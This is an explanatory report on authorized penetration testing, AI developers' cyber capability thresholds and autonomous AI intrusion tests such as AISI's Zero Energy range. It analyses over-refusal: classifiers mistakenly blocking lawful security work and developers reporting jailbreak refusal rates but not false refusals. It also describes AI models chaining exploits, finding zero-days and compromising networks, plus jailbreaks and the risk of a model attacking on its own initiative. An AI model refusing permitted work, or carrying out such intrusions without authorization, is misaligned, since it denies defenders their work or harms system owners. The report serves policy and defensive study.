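# Authorized Penetration Testing and Automated Defense Under End-to-End Cyber Capability Thresholds

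## What penetration testers do and how cyber capability thresholds work

Penetration testers attack computer systems, with the owners' permission, to find and report weaknesses. The work takes the same skills and mostly the same tools as a criminal intrusion, and AI models can now do long stretches of it on their own. The companies that develop these models must also account for criminals who would use them in the same way. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability levels at which a model must have specified safeguards. One such level is the ability to run an end-to-end cyber operation, an intrusion carried through from first reconnaissance to its final goal. Safeguards that keep criminals from using such a model can also stop penetration testers or teams repairing their own software, so developers have to find ways to restrict attackers without blocking defenders.

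### One intrusion, carried out twice

A hypothetical insurance company has a public website, a few hundred office computers and a database of medical claims behind its firewall. It hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could reach that database.

She begins with reconnaissance. She looks up the company's internet addresses in public registration records, collects staff names from its website, and runs a scanning program to see which machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. She then compares the software versions with public lists of known flaws and finds that a page for uploading documents runs a program with a serious flaw. The program's maker released a patch (a repair to the software) months ago, but the company never installed it. To get in, she needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to do something the software's designers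 did not allow. She finds a public one, adapts it, and uses it to get into the web server.

The account she has gained access to can read the website's files and little else. She searches the machine for another weakness and finds a maintenance script that any account can edit but that runs with administrator privileges. She edits the script to gain those privileges herself, a step called privilege escalation. She also finds a password stored on the server and uses it to log in to an internal machine that can't be reached from the internet. From there she moves to other machines, exploring each one, until she reaches the database, a process called lateral movement. She records the heading of a single claim as proof and stops.

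Suppose a criminal targets the same company a month earlier. He reads the same registration records, finds the same unpatched page, uses the same exploit, edits the same script and tries the same password. Someone reading a log of both sets of commands, without names, could not tell the criminal from the tester until the end, when the criminal copies the whole database, encrypts the original and demands money.

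Almost all the differences between the tester's work and a criminal's lie outside the commands they run. The owner agreed to the attack in writing beforehand, and she kept to an agreed list of machines. Afterwards she writes a report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix. She also removes her tools, restores the script and tells the company what she changed, whereas a criminal who cleans up does so to hide.

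The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers alternate between discovery and attack because they have to explore each new machine they reach. Criminals also go through these two phases, but they have no equivalent of reporting or of planning in NIST's sense, which means settling the rules and documenting management's approval. Like criminals, penetration testers should also know how to evade security detection, according to NIST.

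A red team is a group authorized to imitate a real attacker more closely, often without warning the organization's defenders, so that the test covers their alertness as well as the software. The team may face a hardened target, a system configured and defended to resist attack, which lacks the easy flaws found at the insurance company. An attacker may then want a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and for which no patch exists.

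### Permission, scope and the law

A tester's authorization is a set of documents. A contract establishes who is hiring whom. The scope lists the systems the owner allows the tester to touch and the actions the tester may take. Rules of engagement, which NIST describes as detailed guidelines and constraints established before a test starts, govern how the tester works. They may forbid particular tools, limit testing to certain hours, or require the tester to stop before an action that would cause damage.

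Testers can easily exceed their authorized scope by accident. NIST advises testers who receive a list of target addresses to verify that every public address belongs to the client, since a wrong entry would direct the test at someone else's system. It also warns that an active wireless scan can reach devices in the office next door. In both cases, the tester would be using the same techniques without permission.

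Under computer-misuse law, whether access is a crime depends on that permission. In the United Kingdom, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to seek access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. Section 17 defines access as unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from someone who is. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* explains. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the statute, but the statute itself did not change. Such research means access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to make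 that class of devices or services safer. The policy does not protect a person who finds flaws in order to extort the owner, even if that person calls it research.

The CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites a House of Lords decision about an employee who looked up client accounts unrelated to her work. The judges held that such an employee commits the offense only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of her authority. The person must also know she is exceeding those limits; recklessness about them is not enough for the basic offense. The cases concern employees rather than outside testers, but they suggest why both parties to a penetration test want the scope in writing. A written scope protects the tester while she stays within it and provides evidence of what she knew if she exceeds it.

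### Why defenders need the attack itself

Defenders can do much good security work by searching for flaws and patching them, without using exploits. But a vulnerability scanner checks only whether a flaw might exist, and NIST notes that scanners raise many false alarms. A penetration tester confirms that a flaw is real by exploiting it. The tester can also discover that a few modest weaknesses combine to give an attacker a route to the database, which a list of separate flaws would not reveal. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for such combinations.

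A dispute over British law shows how much the proof matters. The Act has no general defense for good-faith research, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to amend it. People briefed on the proposals told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the new defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems and would require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Industry professionals objected that this would make a disclosure nearly worthless, because owners routinely want proof before they act. The Record understood that the government was worried a broader defense would give malicious actors legal cover. Both concerns are reasonable, and an AI developer has to weigh them when deciding whether a model may write a working exploit.

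Automation matters to defenders because penetration testing is slow and expensive. NIST called it labor-intensive, warned that even experienced testers can damage live systems, and thought that testing once a year might be sufficient given the cost. An organization that tests yearly but changes its software every week relies on old results for most of the year. Autonomous penetration testing, in which an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps with little or no human direction, could make tests cheap enough to repeat often. In comments published by Computer Weekly, Sabeen Malik of the security vendor Rapid7 argued that defenders need to run scanning, red-teaming by AI agents and vulnerability research at machine speed. Rapid7 has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the gap between yearly tests and weekly software changes also supports it. The Record's sources said that the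 proposed British legal defense would require accredited researchers to conduct tests personally, and that the proposals did not address work done by an AI system.

An ability that serves both defense and attack is dual use. Lawyers dealt with this problem in ordinary hacking tools long before AI. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offense by supplying a program they believe someone is likely to use for a computer crime. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors to assess that likelihood by considering whether the tool was developed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether it has wide legitimate use. Prosecutors should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, such as whether it went to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or onto an open website. Most of these factors would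 probably favor the supplier of a general AI model, since people use it for many ordinary tasks, such as writing letters and preparing tax returns. The vetting factor is harder to satisfy if anyone can open the model in a browser.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI developers address dual use in their models through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. The developer picks the kinds of harm it considers most serious, such as large cyberattacks. For each one, it describes a level of ability that would make the harm substantially more likely, called a capability threshold. It then tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, which may include a blocking classifier (a separate AI system that checks requests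 and answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous) or limits on who can use the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two such thresholds for cyber capabilities, High and Critical.

Frameworks give special weight to a model's ability to carry out a whole operation because skilled people are scarce. A model that can write an exploit but can't navigate the network once inside still needs a skilled person to finish the job. If a model can do the reconnaissance, entry, privilege escalation and lateral movement by itself, that scarcity no longer limits the number of intrusions or penetration tests.

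A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not what a user intends or whether a system's owner has consented. A model that could have carried out the insurance company's test unaided could also have carried out the criminal's intrusion unaided, because the two are the same up to the last step. Even the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold may come from authorized attacks, since developers measure the ability by having models attack practice networks that the developers or their partners control.

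Drawing the line this way is reasonable because a developer can measure a model's ability before release, but not the intentions of customers who have not yet signed up. The developer also can't control who uses an open-weight model after release, since anyone can download its parameters. Crossing a threshold does not by itself forbid lawful security work, but it does require the developer to add safeguards and decide how they will treat users who have permission. Under the law, that treatment depends on consent, but a safeguard can rely only on the information that reaches the developer.

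### What a developer can see

A request to an AI model usually contains very little of the information needed to tell whether the work is authorized. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch the code or from someone preparing to break in. The legal difference depends entirely on whether the word "my" is true, and the model's developer has no ready way to check. Much of the world's software is open for anyone to copy, so having the code doesn't show what a person intends to do with it.

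Requests aimed at live machines are hardly easier. For a public internet address, the developer could consult the same registration records that NIST recommends to testers. These might show who holds the address, but not whether the holder has agreed to an attack or whether the user obtained that agreement. Inside an organization's network, the records usually don't help even with identifying the holder, because machines there commonly have private addresses, which many unrelated organizations use at the same time. A user could paste a contract into the conversation, but a criminal could paste a forged one, and the model would have only the text to go by.

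Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly observes that valid tests can involve gaining access by unexpected means, escalating privileges, moving laterally and developing an exploit. It distinguishes legitimate from harmful work by who is doing it and under what authorization. For its Claude Fable 5 model, it expected to block such actions until it had better controls for limiting access to known good actors. OpenAI conceded that restrictions of this kind had historically created friction for good-faith work, and began a trusted-access program that gives verified users a more capable model or fewer blocks than the public gets. Verification can supply some information missing from the request, such as who a user is and where she works, but her permission to attack a particular system on a particular day still depends on an agreement with its owner.

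## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds applied to lawful security work

Whether an AI model will help a penetration tester depends partly on how its developer has classified the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT, sets a High and a Critical level for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. The levels are meant to track severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

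### The wording of the two levels

A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (the end-to-end clause) or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (the exploitation clause). OpenAI introduces these with "including", which seems to leave room for other ways.

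The framework does not define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant". A model that reached the insurance company's claims database unaided would have carried out an end-to-end operation, but a target with an unpatched web server is hardly "reasonably hardened". The model might still meet the exploitation clause, since a flaw that leads to a medical database is relevant to any intruder, but only if matching a software version to a public list of flaws counts as discovery.

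The Critical level also has two alternative criteria. A model meets the zero-day clause if, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, all without human intervention. It meets the novel-strategy clause if, given only a general goal, it can invent new ways of attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish. Automating familiar methods does not satisfy either clause.

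OpenAI set the High threshold because a model at that level could multiply existing kinds of attack and so upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It set the Critical threshold because a model at that level could create a threat with no ready precedent, such as a single person breaking into military or industrial systems.

### Which version applies

The version of the framework to apply is still the second, of April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. But OpenAI's publications after that announcement give no sign that a replacement had appeared by mid-November. When the company named its first Critical model on September 1, it restated both Critical clauses in almost the same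 words as in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. In November it classified two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity, in a safety assessment that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Its cyber Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical, but Tier 2 adds one requirement, that the model give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Uplift means how much more someone can do with the model than without it. The framework's examples for Tier 2 include running long, stealthy campaigns and operating consistently enough to avoid discovery.

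The examples don't separate crime from lawful work, though they make the tiers sound more like crime. Red teams also run long, stealthy campaigns, often to test whether the defenders notice, and a small organization can be a penetration-testing firm with six employees.

### What each level obliges OpenAI to do

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for deeper study. If the model has reached High, the group then examines a second report on the planned safeguards. The group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and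 the board can reverse it.

For a High cyber model, OpenAI must have:

- security controls against theft and tampering while it develops the model;
- safeguards against misuse before outside customers get the model;
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful actions nobody asked for, before large-scale use inside the company.

OpenAI also commits to contributing to better cyberdefense policies and tools. This is the only duty at the High level that directly favors defenders, and OpenAI sets no amount or deadline for it.

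OpenAI can make three arguments that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. The first is that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. The second is that monitoring catches malicious users before they do unacceptable damage. The third, which OpenAI calls trust-based access, is that the people with access are trustworthy, which it could support with identity checks, established customer relationships and usage rules for particular groups. This third argument is the framework's basis for treating a penetration tester differently from an anonymous user, but OpenAI does not have to use it. OpenAI presents these safeguards as illustrations and could satisfy the High duties with refusals and monitoring alone.

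OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. A competitor's weaker safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's models easier for lawful testers to use.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 of the framework does not contain a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold.

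On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It set out stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet these controls, while other Astra training and evaluation continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and restarted it once new requirements were in place.

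On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had written down a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that on August 7 it had a suspicion, not a finding, that it did specify controls, and that it stopped the work that fell short of them. The text supports either reading, which is a weakness in a rule OpenAI wrote to constrain itself.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. The company applied its strictest security requirements to all cyber-related research as well as to Astra, which delayed many projects while engineers moved them to the new environments. OpenAI's own security researchers were probably among the first lawful users slowed by the Critical level. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to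 internal use and another before public release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began preparing for the High level before any of its models had reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level. One reason was its models' improvement on a capture-the-flag test, in which the player breaks into prepared systems to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

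In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had treated that way. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the general practice. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Safeguards can therefore affect lawful users before anyone has established that a model meets the definition.

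OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra and claimed positive evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, names it as the first model at the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

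All of this evidence bears on the zero-day clause. It strongly suggests that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is harder to judge, because the announcement describes only a few targets and OpenAI does not explain how closely the experts guided the model. But the framework calls for an overall judgment rather than a count, and caution seems reasonable for a model that has defeated a hardened browser. Evidence for the novel-strategy clause would look more like the test in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where British government testers ran the models against a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in.

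The activities OpenAI cites as evidence are also lawful security work. Companies pay researchers to break into browsers and operating systems this way, and OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, as a good researcher would.

### Four lawful activities set against the clauses

The table below applies the 2025 wording to four kinds of authorized work, assuming that the owner consented and the work succeeded. Each entry states when that success would be evidence that the model meets the clause.

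| Lawful activity | High: end-to-end clause | High: exploitation clause | Critical: zero-day clause | Critical: novel-strategy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester assisted by a model | No, if the tester directs the operation | Only if the model finds and exploits flaws by itself | No, if the tester guides the exploit work | No, if the tester devises the strategy |
| Autonomous penetration test | Yes, if the target is reasonably hardened | Yes, if the model finds the flaws it exploits | Only if it writes zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems | Yes, if the target is hardened, the strategy is new and the model received only a goal |
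| Vulnerability discovery without an exploit | No | In part: it shows discovery but not exploitation | In part: it shows that the model can find zero-days | No |
| Automated patching with proof that the flaw was exploitable | No | Yes, if the model finds the flaw and writes the exploit | Yes, if the flaws are zero-days in hardened critical systems and no person intervenes | No |

One successful penetration test would not be enough to classify a model. The zero-day clause requires success in many systems and at all levels of severity, and one success may be partly luck. A customer's test also does not trigger anything automatically, because OpenAI relies mainly on its own evaluations. However, OpenAI treats those evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do and watches for new techniques that get more out of a model. If a security company published an impressive autonomous test, that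 could give OpenAI a reason to reassess the model.

The bottom row creates a problem for defenders. A model that finds a flaw, proves it is exploitable and then repairs it has done almost entirely beneficial work, but the classification depends only on the finding and the proof. If a team left out the exploit, its results would be much weaker evidence for either clause. But owners routinely want proof before they act, as British security professionals argued in discussions of the proposed research defense, so the same proof that persuades an owner to install a patch also counts toward the threshold.

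Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on human involvement, for reasons that have little to do with danger. An expert who uses a model to work ten times faster may never show that the model has automated anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 version, calls the wording of the High level vague and warns that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. It also describes the Critical level as extremely high, so on this view the definitions are too narrow.

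### Are the definitions too broad?

One objection to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds is that they cover ordinary professional work. The High definition doesn't mention malice, and a "cyber operation" can be a penetration test. The Critical definition refers to cyberattacks, but a penetration test is technically an attack too, and the zero-day clause would fit a team that patches every vulnerability it finds.

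OpenAI's High and Critical definitions classify models and forbid nothing to users, so a complaint about what they forbid is mistaken. Moving a model from one level to another affects a contracted tester only if the resulting safeguards refuse her request, interrupt her work or restrict her access. Even the safeguards against misuse are meant to stop malicious users specifically.

The charge is stronger against the way the definitions are turned into safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's goal for misuse is to prevent malicious actors from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This is close to the Critical definition with "malicious actors" added. The definition describes in some detail what a safeguard has to recognize in a request, but it doesn't describe how to recognize malice.

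OpenAI predicted that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than the company ultimately intended, and it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers until its Daybreak access program could expand. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that mistaken flags could also stop long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the flagged action, but if software was calling the model directly, the task would stop. A mistaken flag could therefore end an autonomous penetration test partway through.

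One defense of the wording is that OpenAI could not measure users' intent before release, when a model has no customers. The company's criteria require that any ability it tracks be measurable. Testers can measure whether a model gets past a browser's defenses, but not why a future user would want it to. Users with bad intentions would also lie about them.

The framework's other duties strengthen this defense. OpenAI must protect a High model from theft, and a thief ignores the terms of use that lawful customers accept. OpenAI must also guard against a model that attacks systems on its own initiative, possibly with no malicious user involved. Both dangers arise from what the model can do, whoever its intended users are, so a definition that exempted authorized work would fit them badly.

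So intent probably doesn't belong in the threshold, but OpenAI could still measure how safeguards affect lawful work before release. It could assemble a few hundred authorized tasks, such as confirming a reported flaw in a customer's own software, and count how many a safeguarded model completes. The framework suggests a related measurement, which is to test monitoring systems for precision, the share of flagged activity that is actually harmful. It also says the Safety Advisory Group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, but it sets no limit on how much legitimate work the safeguards may stop.

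The announcement of Astra's classification shows the same imbalance. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not report how often Astra mistakenly refused legitimate security requests. A developer that publishes only the refusal rate on jailbreak tests has an incentive to raise it even when doing so blocks more of defenders' legitimate work.

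It would also help to train a model to stay within the limits of an authorization. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within the scope that a researcher sets. Such training would make a powerful model safer when its user is honest, but it can't establish that the person who set the scope had the right to do so.

### How other developers draw the line

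Comparing other developers' definitions helps test whether different wording would avoid covering lawful security work. The texts compared here are from 2025, and developers often revise such documents.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by uplift. A model reaches the threshold if it helps people with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because the attack need not be automated, this definition addresses the complaint that OpenAI's High level overlooks a model that makes skilled attackers much faster. It is also more explicitly about harm. But to measure uplift before release, a developer has to observe how much better people or agents perform attack tasks with the model's help, and an improvement on those tasks would also help penetration testers. The work of the assisted tester in the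 table's top row barely counts under OpenAI's clauses but would be much more relevant evidence under Google DeepMind's.

Meta combined the two approaches in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, from which OpenAI took some of its criteria for deciding which harms to track. Meta wanted to prevent outcomes including the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company network protected to best-practice standards, and the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. It rated a model by how much the model contributed to a scenario leading to such an outcome. If the model gave significant uplift, Meta would rate it high risk and not release it, and if the model uniquely enabled the scenario, Meta would stop development.

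The phrase "before defenders could patch them" comes closer than anything else in these texts to separating defense from attack, because it considers whether defenders can fix a flaw in time as well as whether a model can exploit it. An automated team that reliably patches first would be evidence against the harm, though an attacker using the same model could still cause it. To apply the condition, a developer would need to estimate how quickly defenders worldwide install patches, which is much harder than scoring a model on a set of exploits.

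The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. They listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and raised the possibility of giving different users different levels of access. Anthropic could still impose restrictions without a threshold, as it later planned to do with blocks for Claude Fable 5.

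## Autonomous penetration tests on a simulated network and a live one

AI agents carried out penetration tests autonomously in two experiments. In one, published in December 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) ran OpenAI's Astra models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In the other, published in December 2025, American researchers put older agents on a university's live network alongside ten professional testers. The Zero Energy experiment is the better guide to how capable models have become. The university study is more useful for comparing agents with people and for seeing what agents get wrong on machines people depend on.

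### From planted routes to Zero Energy

AISI measures cyber ability on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged the machines and their flaws into what AISI calls sequential attack chains, so a solution always existed. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed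 against a well-defended system.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, helped review its security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise, so nobody could be certain in advance that a way through existed.

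Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, drawing on AISI's technical report, describes the range as a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines belong to three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a separate installation with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research one. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The network also runs endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual computers for malicious activity.

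Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with penetration testing tools. It had a network connection but no internet access and no login for the company's systems. AISI gave each model the goal of recovering the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research forest, with no hints. A hash is a scrambled value computed from a password. Some Windows login methods accept the hash itself, so someone who has it can often log in without the password.

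GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

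Besides trying known exploits in turn, the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals. AISI had not seen this behavior on any earlier range.

### Conditions that helped the models

The models had an easier start than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services, including the domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts), without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise". The runs therefore skipped most of the entry stage, which an end-to-end operation would normally include. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test starting positions both outside and inside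 the network.

The network's endpoint protection was automated, and neither people nor an AI system responded to incidents. A security team that noticed an intruder in the third hour could have disconnected the affected machines long before the fifteenth. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in a computer's memory, because it did not work well on machines simulated inside other simulated machines. Stealing these secrets is a standard way to move through a Windows network, so turning the feature off may have made the attack easier. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onward.

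It is harder to tell whether the network's size and design helped or hindered the attack. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. It has no employees who might click on a malicious link and no forgotten decade-old servers. Real networks have more defenses of some kinds, but they also have more mistakes of nearly every kind. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British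 company networks on their own.

Other conditions probably led AISI to underestimate the models. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, and AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

Twelve successes in 12 runs establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, but not that it would be reliable on others. Results on a wider set of targets are more mixed. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, tests models on real phones, databases and other systems with their defenses in place. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that Irregular plants no flaws and rates each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium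 ones, 39% of Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. (The higher success rate on Hard than on Medium suggests the ratings are rough.) On a separate set of end-to-end attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One run, two uses

If the fictional research company were real and had hired a penetration tester, a run that ended with the administrator's hash would have proved that someone with a network connection and no password could take over its most sensitive systems, and left a record of how. The same run also counts as evidence that the models are dangerous. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reported that the models' behavior on the range supports OpenAI's decision to classify both as Critical.

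The experiment's weaknesses matter less for judging how well the models do ordinary penetration testing than for predicting real attacks. Starting inside the network weakens the claim that the models can break in from outside, but owners often ask testers to start there to learn what an intruder could do after getting a first foothold. The lack of defenders is a serious gap for predicting a criminal campaign or imitating a red team. It matters less for an ordinary penetration test, where the defenders may know about the work and let it proceed.

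AISI's measure of success leaves out much of what a network owner pays for in a penetration test. AISI counted a run as solved if the model supplied one correct hash. A run could count as solved even if the model missed ten other routes or crashed several servers. AISI also didn't require the model to write a report or clean up afterward.

A lawful tester also can't simply buy what AISI tested, because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections, with extra vetting for wider access. The results therefore describe what a tester could do with full access, which may be well beyond what an ordinary account allows.

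There is some evidence that defenders benefit from this kind of search when they do have access. In a separate project, AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a cloud setup. One of them found five steps that together let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. It used less than £150 worth of tokens, the units of text developers use to price model use. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compares the skill involved to the one its ranges assess. The NCSC's Paul Chichester made a broader claim in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. He is well placed to know, but his claim can't be checked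 without a count of what the models found and how much of it was real.

### Ten professionals and several agents on a live network

Simulations give limited evidence of how an agent performs on systems in daily use, as DSIT and NCSC acknowledged in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), when the two government bodies began trying frontier models in public-sector defense. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison on a live network. Its models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

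The target was a large research university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. It had 12 sections, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them. Every tester, human or AI, had the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work over four days.

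They also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model keeps a task list, creates sub-agents as needed and assigns them work. When a scan turns up something interesting, ARTEMIS sends a sub-agent to investigate while the others carry on, with up to eight working at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and a second used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours, to match the time the humans had. They also tested six existing agents, including OpenAI's programming tool Codex and two versions of a research agent called CyAgent.

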